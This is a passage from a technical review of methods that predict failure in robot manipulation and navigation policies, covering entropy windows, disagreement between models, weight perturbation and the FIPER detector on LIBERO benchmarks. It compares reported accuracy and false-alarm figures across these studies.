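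Suppose a failed run lasts 400 steps. Its entropy is 1.00 for the 20 steps just before the robot drops a cup and 0.10 for the other 380, so the average is 0.145. A successful run with a constant entropy of 0.15 would rank as riskier, because the 380 low-entropy steps pull down the failed run's average.

The first change is to average entropy within a sliding window of w steps and use the highest average as the run's score. With w = 50, the failed run scores 0.46, since its highest-scoring window contains the 20 uncertain steps and 30 ordinary ones. The successful run still scores 0.15.

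Taking the highest single entropy value did worse than taking the overall average, as did averaging the highest 5% of values or using a smooth approximation of the maximum. Tang and colleagues attribute this to brief peaks that also occur in successful runs while the robot handles objects. On LIBERO-10, performance improved as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then stayed level up to 90. Windows of 50 to 90 steps last about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, long enough to smooth out a brief peak.

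The second change gives more weight to entropy when the robot's movement is unstable. For each of the seven parts of the action, the method checks whether the command has changed sign since the previous step, for example from left to right. It multiplies the entropy by α after such a reversal and by 1 − α otherwise. With α = 0.9, entropy counts nine times as much after a reversal. The rationale is that back-and-forth movement often precedes failure.

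The third change gives each of the seven parts its own weight, between 1 and 10. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings, tunes these weights together with w and α. The objective is to maximize AUROC on half of the runs, whose outcomes are labelled. The results below come from testing on the other half.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
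| Average over the whole run | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Average with reversal weights | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window with reversal weights | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All three changes, tuned | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| Failure rate of the task alone (calculated) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The window accounts for most of the gain, adding between 0.06 and 0.23. Reversal weights add no more than 0.04, with or without the window. Tuning adds 0.10 on LIBERO-10 and about 0.02 on Spatial and Object, but lowers the result on Goal by 0.03.

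The tuned settings also cast doubt on the rationale for the reversal weights. The tuned α was 0.95 on Spatial and LIBERO-10, as expected, but 0.05 on Object and Goal, where entropy therefore counted 19 times as much when the movement was steady as when it reversed. With nine settings and about 250 labelled runs per suite, some of these values may be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues checked for overfitting by applying the settings from Spatial to the other suites. The AUROC was 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10, far above the plain averages, but each was within 0.02 of the untuned 70-step window's score. The window seems to transfer well to the other suites, while the tuned weights add little outside the suite they were tuned on.

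The last row of the table is calculated from the study's success rates for each task, which vary widely. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs on the easiest task and 22% on the hardest. A score that simply assigned each run its task's failure rate, ignoring what happened during the run, would have an AUROC of 0.69 on LIBERO-10. The highest window alone reaches 0.70. Entropy on this suite may therefore be higher on hard tasks without helping to predict which attempts at a given task will fail. On the other three suites, the window clearly outperforms the task's failure rate, so task difficulty alone cannot explain its performance there.

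Run length may also contribute to the window's gain. Suppose any 70-step window has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold for harmless reasons. A successful run with four separate windows then exceeds it 34% of the time, and a failed run with seven exceeds it 52% of the time, even if entropy contains no information about failure. An average over the whole run lacks this advantage. But the token scores in *SAFE* had the same advantage and stayed near chance on OpenVLA, so length alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Cutting the runs to equal length would show how much of the gain remains.

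A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate classification. On Object, the fully tuned method had the highest AUROC, but it classified only 69% of test runs correctly at the threshold chosen on the tuning half. Always predicting success would be right for about 68% of the suite's runs.

### Brief peaks or sustained uncertainty

Research on navigation seems to suggest the opposite. In *AdaNav*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied robots that follow written directions through indoor spaces by turning, moving forward or stopping. They computed the average entropy of the tokens generated at each step and compared successful runs with failed ones. The peaks were about equally high in both groups, but the averages differed. Entropy peaked briefly and then settled in successful runs, while it stayed high in failed runs, especially in the later steps.

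Ding and colleagues found averages over a whole run informative, while Tang and colleagues found them no better than chance on LIBERO-10, though quite good on Spatial. The two studies agree that a momentary peak is not very informative, because successful runs have such peaks too. The best-performing score in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* measures uncertainty sustained over several seconds, even though the paper emphasizes brief spikes. Counted in steps, that score's window would cover an entire navigation run, which averages about 55 steps in *AdaNav*, but a navigation step is a whole turn or move forward, whereas an arm step lasts a twentieth of a second.

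The best window may therefore depend on how long a failure keeps the robot uncertain. A robot arm that misses a grasp may be uncertain only while its fingers are near the object, then continue confidently with an empty hand. A robot that takes a wrong turn in a building stays lost, so its uncertainty can persist. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and an engineer would still have to find out which pattern failures follow in a new task.

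Entropy has limited value as a warning if it rises mainly after the robot is lost. Ding and colleagues show that failed runs have higher entropy towards the end, but they don't show how often entropy rises before the wrong turn.

In *AdaNav*, high entropy prompts the robot to reason in words before it acts, such as by describing the scene or summarizing its progress. Early in training, the average of all past entropies determines when the robot reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards progress towards the goal and penalizes long reasoning, gradually takes over this decision. The trained robots reasoned roughly 2.5 times per run, and 71% of these steps occurred in difficult runs. Success was 7% higher than with reasoning at fixed intervals. Because training refined the trigger, this result does not show that entropy alone would have been enough to time the reasoning well.

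How much a false alarm matters also depends on how the robot responds to high entropy. If it pauses to reason at a harmless fork, it loses a little computing time, and the pause may help it settle on a route. *SCALE* similarly has the robot explore more broadly in perception and action when uncertainty is high, without needing several predictions. Entropy that is good enough for these purposes may still be too unreliable for an alarm that stops the robot or calls a person.

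### What timing cannot separate

In the earlier example of the box and the vase, smoothing ranks the vase higher only if the policy chooses its route quickly. A 70-step window has the same limit. If entropy is 0.69 while the policy is undecided at the box and 0.10 at ordinary steps, 20 steps of indecision give a window average of 0.27. A window entirely at the vase averages only 0.20, so the harmless choice ranks higher however long the danger lasts. Averaging over the whole run lets a long period at the vase count for more, but it also dilutes both signals, as in the example of the dropped cup.

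If the policy is more confident, reading its entropy over time cannot help. When it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong direction, its entropy at the vase is 0.06, below the ordinary level. That low value reduces the average, and neither a maximum nor a window will single it out.

Reversal weights help with a different problem, switching routes halfway, which can cause a collision. With α = 0.9, the entropy shrinks from 0.69 to 0.07 if the robot keeps to one route past the box, because its commands don't change sign. If it wavers between left and right, the entropy at each reversal stays at 0.62. But a smooth movement towards the vase also involves no reversals, so its entropy shrinks to 0.02 and still ranks below the box's.

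Some harmless uncertainty is prolonged and unsteady. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues imagine demonstrators who open and close the gripper at random while the robot's hand is empty. A policy that imitates them is uncertain about the gripper throughout the movement, although the gripper's state makes no difference to the task. A window would preserve this uncertainty because it lasts, and reversal weights would amplify it if opening and closing have opposite signs. The tuned weights in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* would amplify it further, since the gripper received the maximum weight of 10 in all four suites. That weight makes sense on LIBERO if uncertainty about the gripper accompanies missed grasps, but it would cause false alarms for a policy trained on these demonstrations.

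More accurate action probabilities would not solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) proposes ways to make a VLA's confidence match how often its predicted actions are correct. In the gripper example, the confidence is already accurate because the policy gives each option a probability of 0.5 and demonstrators choose each half the time, yet the task succeeds every time. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues conclude that a detector has to learn from the outcomes of whole runs, because a correct probability for one action need not predict success.

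### Learning which patterns precede failure

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to estimate, at each step of a run, the chance that the run will succeed. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and retains information about earlier steps. In one version, the network's only inputs were the policy's token probabilities. They trained it with temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the estimate at the next step, and the last one towards the actual outcome.

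On OpenVLA and unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, this detector had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for average entropy. In the same test, the two original detectors from *SAFE*, which use internal activations, reached 0.69 and 0.70. This is the best evidence for the contextual view, because it shows that token probabilities contain information about failure that averages and maxima lose. Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels, since the same network reached 0.72 when every estimate was trained directly on the final outcome.

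The advantage of using only probabilities over using internal activations was small and did not hold in every test. On UniVLA, another VLA that outputs tokens, the detector using only probabilities led the best detector using activations by less than 0.01 on unseen LIBERO tasks. On π0-FAST in LIBERO, it scored 0.83, against 0.86 for the recurrent detector from *SAFE*. On recordings from two real robots, the best detector using activations led by about 0.10. *INSIGHT* (2025) also learns from the uncertainty of individual tokens, to predict when a robot should ask for help.

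A detector of this kind can learn to ignore the uncertainty at the box. If many labelled runs pass the box with probabilities near 0.50 and succeed, training lowers the estimated risk for that pattern. The vase is harder because a detector that receives only probabilities must give the same score to any two runs with the same sequence of probabilities. If a probability of 0.95 usually leads to success in familiar scenes, the detector will give it a low risk score at the vase too. Labelled failures help only if the new failure resembles them in the inputs the detector receives. Römer, Kobras and colleagues address this problem by pairing action-chunk entropy with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is.

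The unseen tasks in these tests are also only moderately new, since they use the same simulator, robot and action format as the training tasks, so the same signs of failure may recur. Even so, the score of the recurrent detector in *SAFE* fell from 0.93 on seen tasks to 0.84 on unseen ones with π0-FAST, although it did not fall with OpenVLA. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied their LIBERO-10 detector to OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, its AUROC was only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a detector trained on other tasks with that arm. The transferred detector's probability estimates were also poor, with a mean squared error of 0.41, while predicting a 50% chance of success every time would give 0.25.

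The need for labels also makes entropy less attractive. Entropy takes almost no time to compute, but learning to interpret it requires failed runs. The real-robot experiments in *SAFE* used 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures, along with as many successes. Since the detector did not carry over from the simulation to the WidowX arm, engineers would probably have to collect new failures for each new robot or environment, including some from the kinds of unfamiliar scene the detector is meant to catch.

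## The case for measuring disagreement between models

Detectors that learn to interpret entropy need recorded failures to train on, and they can't distinguish runs with the same sequence of probabilities. In principle, comparing several models avoids both problems. Disagreement between models that fit the same demonstrations shows where the demonstrations don't determine what a model should predict, whereas repeated samples from one model show which choices it learned from them.

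The same reasoning applies to policies that turn noise into actions. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) shows that either a choice between valid actions or an unfamiliar input can distort a single model's velocity field. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty in pre-trained flow policies as the variation in predictions across plausible sets of weights. Two other methods measure that variation directly, one by training a second model and the other by making small random changes to the first.

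### From mutual information to velocity fields

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues start from mutual information, which is also the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the averaged prediction p̄:

I = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

For a flow-matching policy, neither p_m nor p̄ is available as a table of probabilities. The first step is therefore to remove p̄. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from one model to an average of models is never larger than the average of the divergences to each of them. This gives an upper bound that needs only pairs of models:

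I ≤ (1/M²) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

The sum runs over all pairs i and j. The bound is approximate because a few trained models stand in for all the plausible ones.

The second step expresses each pairwise divergence through the velocity fields. Let s be the stage of generation, from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished action chunk), and let x_s be a partly finished chunk produced by model 1. Then

KL(p_1 ‖ p_2) = ∫ s/(1−s) · E‖v_1(x_s, o) − v_2(x_s, o)‖² ds

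with the integral running from s = 0 to s = 1. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero at s = 0 and accumulates as the noise turns into actions. At each stage it grows in proportion to the squared difference between the two velocities. The factor s/(1−s) appears because, for this way of mixing noise and data, a difference in velocity corresponds to a difference s/(1−s) times as large in the slope of the log-density. The identity holds for exact velocity fields, so with trained networks it gives an estimate.

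The weight is concentrated in the late stages. With ten integration steps, it is 0 at the first step, 0.11 at s = 0.1, 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, the last step, which carries 47% of the total weight. In the continuous formula the weight grows without limit as s approaches 1, but the procedure never evaluates it at s = 1.

With two models, the procedure draws a small batch of random noise samples and uses the first model to turn them into action chunks. At each of the ten steps, it also computes the second model's velocity for the same partly finished chunk, squares the difference between the two velocities and multiplies it by the weight. It then swaps the models' roles, repeats the process and averages the two totals to get the velocity-field disagreement. For two models, this is twice the bound above because the average leaves out each model's comparison with itself, but a constant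 factor does not change any ranking.

The measure compares the two networks' predictions on the same partly finished chunk, so identical networks always score zero, even if their samples follow several different routes. If it compared finished actions drawn independently from each network, identical networks could appear to disagree.

### Does disagreement track missing knowledge?

Training a large VLA several times from scratch would be too expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one pre-trained model, SmolVLA, on the same data in different random orders. The data covered 30 tasks from the three shorter LIBERO suites and three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. In each of 15 further rounds, they added five randomly chosen LIBERO-10 demonstrations and continued training. After each round, they computed each task's average score on its starting images and compared it with the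 task's success rate over 30 runs.

The rank correlation between disagreement and success was −0.71, so tasks with more disagreement usually had lower success rates. The table reverses the sign, so that 1 means a perfect ranking. It also includes two more policies from a revised version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). FastWAM is built on a video model and also learns to predict future images.

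| Score | SmolVLA (0.55 billion parameters) | X-VLA (0.9 billion) | FastWAM (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Spread of actions from the same noise, across models | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between independently sampled actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy, one model | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

Velocity-field disagreement ranks first for all three policies, and the entropy of a single policy's samples ranks last of the four measures. For FastWAM, action-chunk entropy tended to be higher on the tasks the policy did well. The study also lists an "entropy" baseline, which has a correlation of 0.10 on SmolVLA. That baseline measures how well the language backbone predicts its own image and text input, not the entropy of action tokens, which SmolVLA does not have.

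These correlations are suited to finding tasks that need more data. Only three of the ten tasks were in the initial training data, so the policy's knowledge differed a great deal between tasks. The test is less informative about alarms, since it uses only the first image of a run and compares different tasks. A score could rank the tasks perfectly without indicating which attempt at a given task will fail. Römer and colleagues mention scenes that look simple at the start but involve difficult physical contact later.

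Another test changed only the wording of the instruction, for example from "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Across five increasingly altered versions, velocity-field disagreement rose most consistently as success fell.

Adding relevant demonstrations should reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a more direct test of disagreement is whether demonstrations collected where it is high help more than randomly chosen ones. With 75 new demonstrations, SmolVLA's success rate was 67% when disagreement guided the selection and 55% when selection was random. Selecting by the spread of actions from the same noise, the second score in the table, gave 64%.

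The comparison between those two scores is weaker than it looks, because each score's result uses the setting that gave it the highest final success. This setting controls how strongly selection favours uncertain tasks. At the value that suited the second score best, that score reached 64% and velocity-field disagreement reached 59%. The revised study adds firmer evidence for velocity-field disagreement, which led in nine of ten repetitions on Push-T. On a real robot with three tasks, it reached 47% success after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

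### What the detection rates imply for false alarms

In the original failure-detection test, Römer and colleagues ran the final SmolVLA policy 30 times on each LIBERO-10 task and set the detector's thresholds from ten successful runs per task. The detector was 67% accurate and caught 79% of the failures.

The two figures together imply many false alarms. If 67% is a balanced accuracy, the share of successful runs without an alarm is 2 × 0.67 − 0.79, or 0.55, so the detector flagged 45% of the successes. If it is the share of all runs classified correctly, the policy's success rate, also 67%, implies that the detector flagged 39% of the successes. Either way, the 300 runs would contain about 78 correct alarms and between 78 and 90 false ones. The thresholds were set for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. Part of the gap may be due to having only ten calibration runs per task.

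The revised study replaces this experiment with three new ones and reports both kinds of error. One uses LIBERO-Plus, a variant of LIBERO that alters camera positions, lighting, object layout and other features. Another uses a real robot, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan added to the background. The third uses Push-T with no changes to the scene.

| Test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of action-chunk entropy |
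|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Real robot | 60% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The thresholds in these tests were set for a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The rate on Push-T is close to that, as expected, because its test runs resemble the calibration runs. On LIBERO-Plus the rate is more than three times as high, and the detector flagged 46% of the successful runs with altered camera positions. Disagreement between the models rises in unfamiliar scenes even when the policy succeeds in them, so the score may correctly measure missing knowledge and still give a false alarm about failure.

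The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. The policy succeeded in 49% of the LIBERO-Plus runs, and about three in four alarms were correct. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce 92 correct alarms and 306 false ones.

Disagreement still produced fewer false alarms than detectors that react only to how unusual the observation is. On LIBERO-Plus, two such detectors caught 99% of the failures but flagged about 64% of the successes. Action-chunk entropy flagged 25% of the successes, fewer than disagreement did, but caught only 75% of the failures. Entropy and disagreement differed in balanced accuracy by only 0.04, much less than one would expect from their correlations with task success.

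The Push-T result is the least favourable, since the detector missed 62% of the failures. The policy learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of its runs, so most failures happened in ordinary conditions. Two networks trained on the same few demonstrations may have the same weaknesses. Forks could also contribute, because Zhang and colleagues found that separately trained Push-T policies often commit to different directions, which would make two models disagree in successful runs and raise the threshold. Römer and colleagues did not test either explanation. They describe the Push-T demonstrations as containing several valid strategies, although Mazza and colleagues counted only 1.01 options there on average.

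The second network also adds computation. In Römer and colleagues' standard configuration, inference took 1.53 times as long as the policy normally does. Comparing a single action sample at a single stage reduced this to 1.19 times, with a small loss of accuracy. Using four networks raised the balanced accuracy on the real robot from 0.73 to 0.78 but took 2.48 times as long.

### Perturbing one model instead of training several

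Lee and Har avoid training a second network. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection, adds small random changes to the weights of the existing policy and measures how much its actions change. The k-th variant replaces a weight matrix W with

W_k = W + (σ/√d) · A_k B_kᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix and σ controls the strength of the change. A_k and B_k are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Their product has the same size as W but a rank of at most 64, hence the name low-rank perturbation. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, a full random change would require about 4.2 million numbers, while A_k and B_k together hold about 262,000.

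Lee and Har applied the method to π0.5, a flow-matching successor of π0. They made random changes to one type of matrix in every layer but the first of the vision-language component and left the action expert untouched, so the variants differ in how they process the scene and the instruction. Each variant keeps its changes for the whole run, so it behaves like a consistent alternative model.

At every planning step, the original policy and four variants each generate an action chunk from the same starting noise. The score is the variance of the five chunks, averaged over all future steps and all parts of the action. Because all five start from the same noise, the variance comes from the changed weights. The robot carries out only the original policy's chunk.

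Randomly perturbing a trained policy's weights might reveal epistemic uncertainty because training constrains the policy tightly in situations like the demonstrations. Small changes to the weights should barely affect its actions there, but may have larger effects in other situations. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. A second trained network has learned to reproduce the demonstrations, whereas a randomly perturbed one may no longer do so. Large changes could also make the actions vary everywhere, and very small ones might not show any difference between situations.

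The strength σ therefore matters, and choosing it requires labelled failures. For π0.5 in simulation, Lee and Har chose 0.6 because it gave the highest AUROC on ordinary LIBERO-10 runs. For OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that predicts continuous actions without noise, the best value was 0.05. For π0.5 on a real robot, it was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. The method needs no further training, but an engineer who used the simulation setting on the real robot could get a useless score.

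Römer and colleagues also tried replacing their second trained network with a perturbed copy. On the real robot, this achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the standard two-network version. Perturbing only the action expert gave at most 0.62, which supports Lee and Har's decision to change the vision-language component. When the noise in that component was too strong, accuracy fell below 0.46.

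### Results under changed scenes

Lee and Har tested their method on 6,000 LIBERO-PRO runs, 500 for each of 12 combinations of suite and type of change. Position changes move the objects, environment changes alter the surroundings, and object changes alter features such as colour or size. The table gives the AUROC. "Sampling" is the variance of five action chunks generated from different noise, and action-chunk entropy uses the same five chunks.

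| Change and suite | Policy success | Sampling | Action-chunk entropy | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Spatial | 43.8% | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
| Position, Object | 21.0% | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.640 |
| Position, Goal | 32.8% | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Position, LIBERO-10 | 11.0% | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.852 |
| Environment, Spatial | 42.2% | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.823 |
| Environment, Object | 75.8% | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
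| Environment, Goal | 51.6% | 0.736 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| Environment, LIBERO-10 | 70.8% | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.872 |
| Object, Spatial | 97.8% | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Object, Object | 93.6% | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.958 |
| Object, Goal | 84.8% | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.892 |
| Object, LIBERO-10 | 66.6% | 0.849 | 0.914 | 0.878 |
| Average | | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.866 |

Weight perturbation outperforms sampling in all 12 rows. Both scores use the variance of five chunks and differ only in whether the weights or the noise vary, so this comparison is the best evidence for Lee and Har's approach. The advantage remains with only one perturbed copy, which had an average AUROC of 0.852, still higher than sampling with five chunks.

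The comparison with action-chunk entropy is much closer. Entropy does better in six of the 12 rows, including all three for LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks. The average difference of 0.023 comes mostly from the Object suite with moved objects. Without that row, the averages are 0.886 for perturbation and 0.880 for entropy.

Entropy and sampling use the same action chunks but differ by 0.029 on average, so how a detector summarizes the spread matters about as much as the source of the spread. Entropy is computed only from the hand's position and ignores the distance between groups of samples, while the variance covers all seven parts of the action. An entropy over the perturbed variants might combine the two advantages, but Lee and Har did not compute one.

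When the objects in the Object suite moved, the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs, yet sampling did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484. This is possibly because the policy still reaches confidently for the object's old position, so different noise leads to nearly the same movement. Perturbing the weights reveals some of this fragility and raises the AUROC to 0.640. However, balanced accuracy at the alarm threshold was only 0.613, so the detector still made many errors where a confidence measure was most needed.

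The thresholds also transferred imperfectly to the changed scenes. Perturbation had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.760, followed by sampling at 0.712 and action-chunk entropy at 0.706. On average, perturbation raised its alarms slightly more than halfway through the failed runs, somewhat later than sampling did.

For the real-robot test, Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of placing a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, perturbation reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for sampling and 0.716 for action-chunk entropy. A novelty detector based on random networks scored highest, at 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely tied to failure in a constrained setting with only one task. The same type of detector averaged 0.736 in simulation, so it may not do as well on more varied tasks. The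 exact differences are also uncertain because there were only 50 test runs.

### What happens at a fork

The argument for disagreement assumes that plausible models agree where the demonstrations branch. Whether they do depends on the measure and on what the models have learned. The table compares two hypothetical models, A and B, in the earlier examples of the box, where left and right are both safe, and the vase, where the policy has no recordings to rely on. Suppose the two routes are 20 centimetres apart. The distance column gives the average distance between movements sampled independently from A and B. The KL column gives the average of the KL divergences between A and B, taken in both directions, which velocity-field disagreement estimates.

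| Situation | A, left / right | B, left / right | Distance | KL | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, same even mix | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 10.0 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Box, different proportions | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 11.6 cm | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Box, each model has nearly lost one route | 0.976 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.976 | 19.1 cm | 3.53 | 0.58 |
| Vase, models extrapolate differently | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 18.1 cm | 2.65 | 0.49 |
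| Vase, models share a wrong habit | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.9 cm | 0 | 0 |

Plain distance fails even in the first row. The models are identical, but they go in opposite directions half the time, so the average distance is 10 centimetres. Two models that chose grasps 4 centimetres apart on an unfamiliar object would score lower, even though their disagreement is more serious. This may partly explain why the distance between sampled actions correlated more weakly with success in the SmolVLA test, although the test did not isolate forks.

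In the second row, the models have learned both routes but in different proportions. The mutual information of 0.08 correctly measures uncertainty about how often demonstrators go left, and more demonstrations would reduce it. That uncertainty doesn't affect safety, because either route works. If successful calibration runs contain such forks, they can raise the alarm threshold to about 0.08. The vase's score of 0.49 would still exceed that threshold. But if B were merely less sure than A at the vase, the score would drop to 0.10, barely above the threshold.

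Velocity-field disagreement responds to differences in route proportions mainly in the middle of generation. The weight is small early on, and late in the process a chunk is already close to one route, so two models that have both learned that route complete it in nearly the same way. If one model does not generate that route, its velocity points elsewhere when the weight is largest. The score can then be very high, as in the third row, where the KL value exceeds the one at the vase. Mutual information between two models cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but KL divergence has no upper limit. The bound that makes velocity-field disagreement computable can therefore exaggerate a harmless difference between models that each generate only one safe route.

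Models fine-tuned from a shared base model might keep its preference between routes, as perturbed copies might, but using the same noise doesn't guarantee the same route. A small change in the weights can move the boundary between noise samples that lead left and those that lead right, so samples near the boundary can switch routes. If a variant changes the route probabilities from 0.50 each to 0.55 and 0.45, about one noise sample in twenty leads to the other route. When one of five variants switches and the routes are a distance D apart, the variance is 0.16 D². Five independent samples at an even fork have an expected variance of 0.20 D², so an occasional false alarm could be almost as strong as one from ordinary sampling.

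The published experiments do not show how often any of this happens. Perturbation's lead over sampling on LIBERO-PRO may come partly from ignoring harmless choices. But Mazza and colleagues found an average of only 1.03 options on LIBERO, so most of the lead may have other causes, such as a better response to moved objects.

Römer and colleagues came closest to a controlled test with a small artificial problem. They trained five flow-matching models on data in which every input had two equally likely groups of outputs, with training inputs drawn only from a ring. Velocity-field disagreement was low on the ring and high away from it, so the presence of two groups did not by itself produce high disagreement. However, at some inputs on the ring, the groups' centres are only one standard deviation apart and the groups merge into a single hump, while at others the centres are more than three standard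 deviations apart. Two separate routes around a box would be a sharper test, particularly with networks that tend to learn only one of them.

The case in the last row of the table is more dangerous. If both models learned the same wrong habit, their disagreement is zero and triggers no alarm, although each model's entropy is still 0.20. Adding more models trained on the same demonstrations would not help if they all learned the habit. Such habits are a realistic concern. In one of Lee and Har's runs, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had stood in the training data, even though the plate was now somewhere else.

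In that run the perturbation score crossed its threshold before the robot failed, so the variants did not all repeat the original policy's movement closely. But the low AUROC in the Object suite with moved objects suggests that the method often works less well. In the LIBERO-Plus experiment, SmolVLA's success rate fell to 6% when the instructions changed, and Römer and colleagues excluded those runs because they contained too few successes. If the policies failed by ignoring the new wording, two of them could predict similar actions for the same wrong task. To catch a mistake that all the models share, a detector needs information beyond their predicted actions, such as how far the current scene is from anything in the recordings.

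## The case for adding a second signal

A failure detector can keep the entropy score and add a second one that measures something else. For example, an unfamiliarity score could separate the ordinary scene at the box from the unusual one at the vase without a second policy. The detector could also check whether the robot's successive plans agree, since constant changes of plan are a worse sign than a choice between two good routes. Researchers have built detectors on both ideas, but they disagree about whether an alarm should require two high scores or only one.

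### Requiring both novelty and entropy

FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime) is the detector for which Römer, Kobras and colleagues developed action-chunk entropy. It combines that entropy with a novelty score from random network distillation. Two small networks receive the policy's own encoding of the current observation. One of them, the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each encoding into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers for encodings from successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

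novelty = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

Here e is the encoding, f is the predictor and g is the target. The predictor has learned to match the target only on successful runs, so its error is small in similar scenes and usually larger in others. The score does not depend on the policy's actions and can be high even when the policy is confident.

To compute the entropy, FIPER has the policy generate 30 to 256 action chunks at each planning step, depending on the task. It sums each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. FIPER trains the predictor and sets both thresholds on the same successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

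Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee on false alarms strictly requires separate runs for training the predictor and setting the threshold. The predictor's error tends to be lower on runs it was trained on, so a threshold based on those runs may be too low for new ones.

### The four combinations of novelty and entropy

The table shows how FIPER responds to each combination of novelty and entropy, compared with a detector that needs only one high score.

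| Scene | Entropy | Example | Alarm if both are high (FIPER) | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low | Carrying the cup across an empty table | No | No |
| Familiar | High | Choosing between two safe routes past the box | No | Yes |
| Novel | Low | Moving confidently towards the vase's handle | No | Yes |
| Novel | High | Sampled movements scatter around an unknown object | Yes | Yes |

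FIPER correctly raises no alarm for the choice at the box. But high entropy in a familiar scene could also come from a step the policy performs badly, such as a grasp it often misses, and FIPER raises no alarm there either. The vase is the more serious problem. FIPER raises an alarm only when entropy is high, so it misses a policy that is confidently wrong, however strange the scene is.

The result also depends on which runs the engineers use for calibration. If several of them pass a box, the predictor learns to treat boxes as familiar, but the entropy threshold again rises too high to catch the vase. If none of them do, the vase triggers an alarm, but the box triggers a false alarm because it is also new to the predictor.

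Römer and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems, which is that varied demonstrations can raise the entropy threshold and cause the detector to miss failures. Engineers could train the predictor on all the demonstrations and use only runs without forks to set the entropy threshold, but they would need to know which runs those are.

### How much the novelty condition helps

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Simulated robots pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour (Sorting), stacked blocks (Stacking) or pushed the T-shaped block (Push-T). Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the test runs included changes such as different block sizes, target locations or starting positions. Each task had its own small diffusion or flow-matching policy, so the results do not cover large VLAs. Lee and Har later used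 both signals as baselines for a large VLA.

The table gives averages over the five tasks. The alarm time is the share of the time limit that had passed when the alarm went off, counting only the failures the detector caught.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar encodings | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
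| Learned density of familiar encodings | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation on actions | 43% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Consistency of successive plans (STAC) | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Novelty score alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

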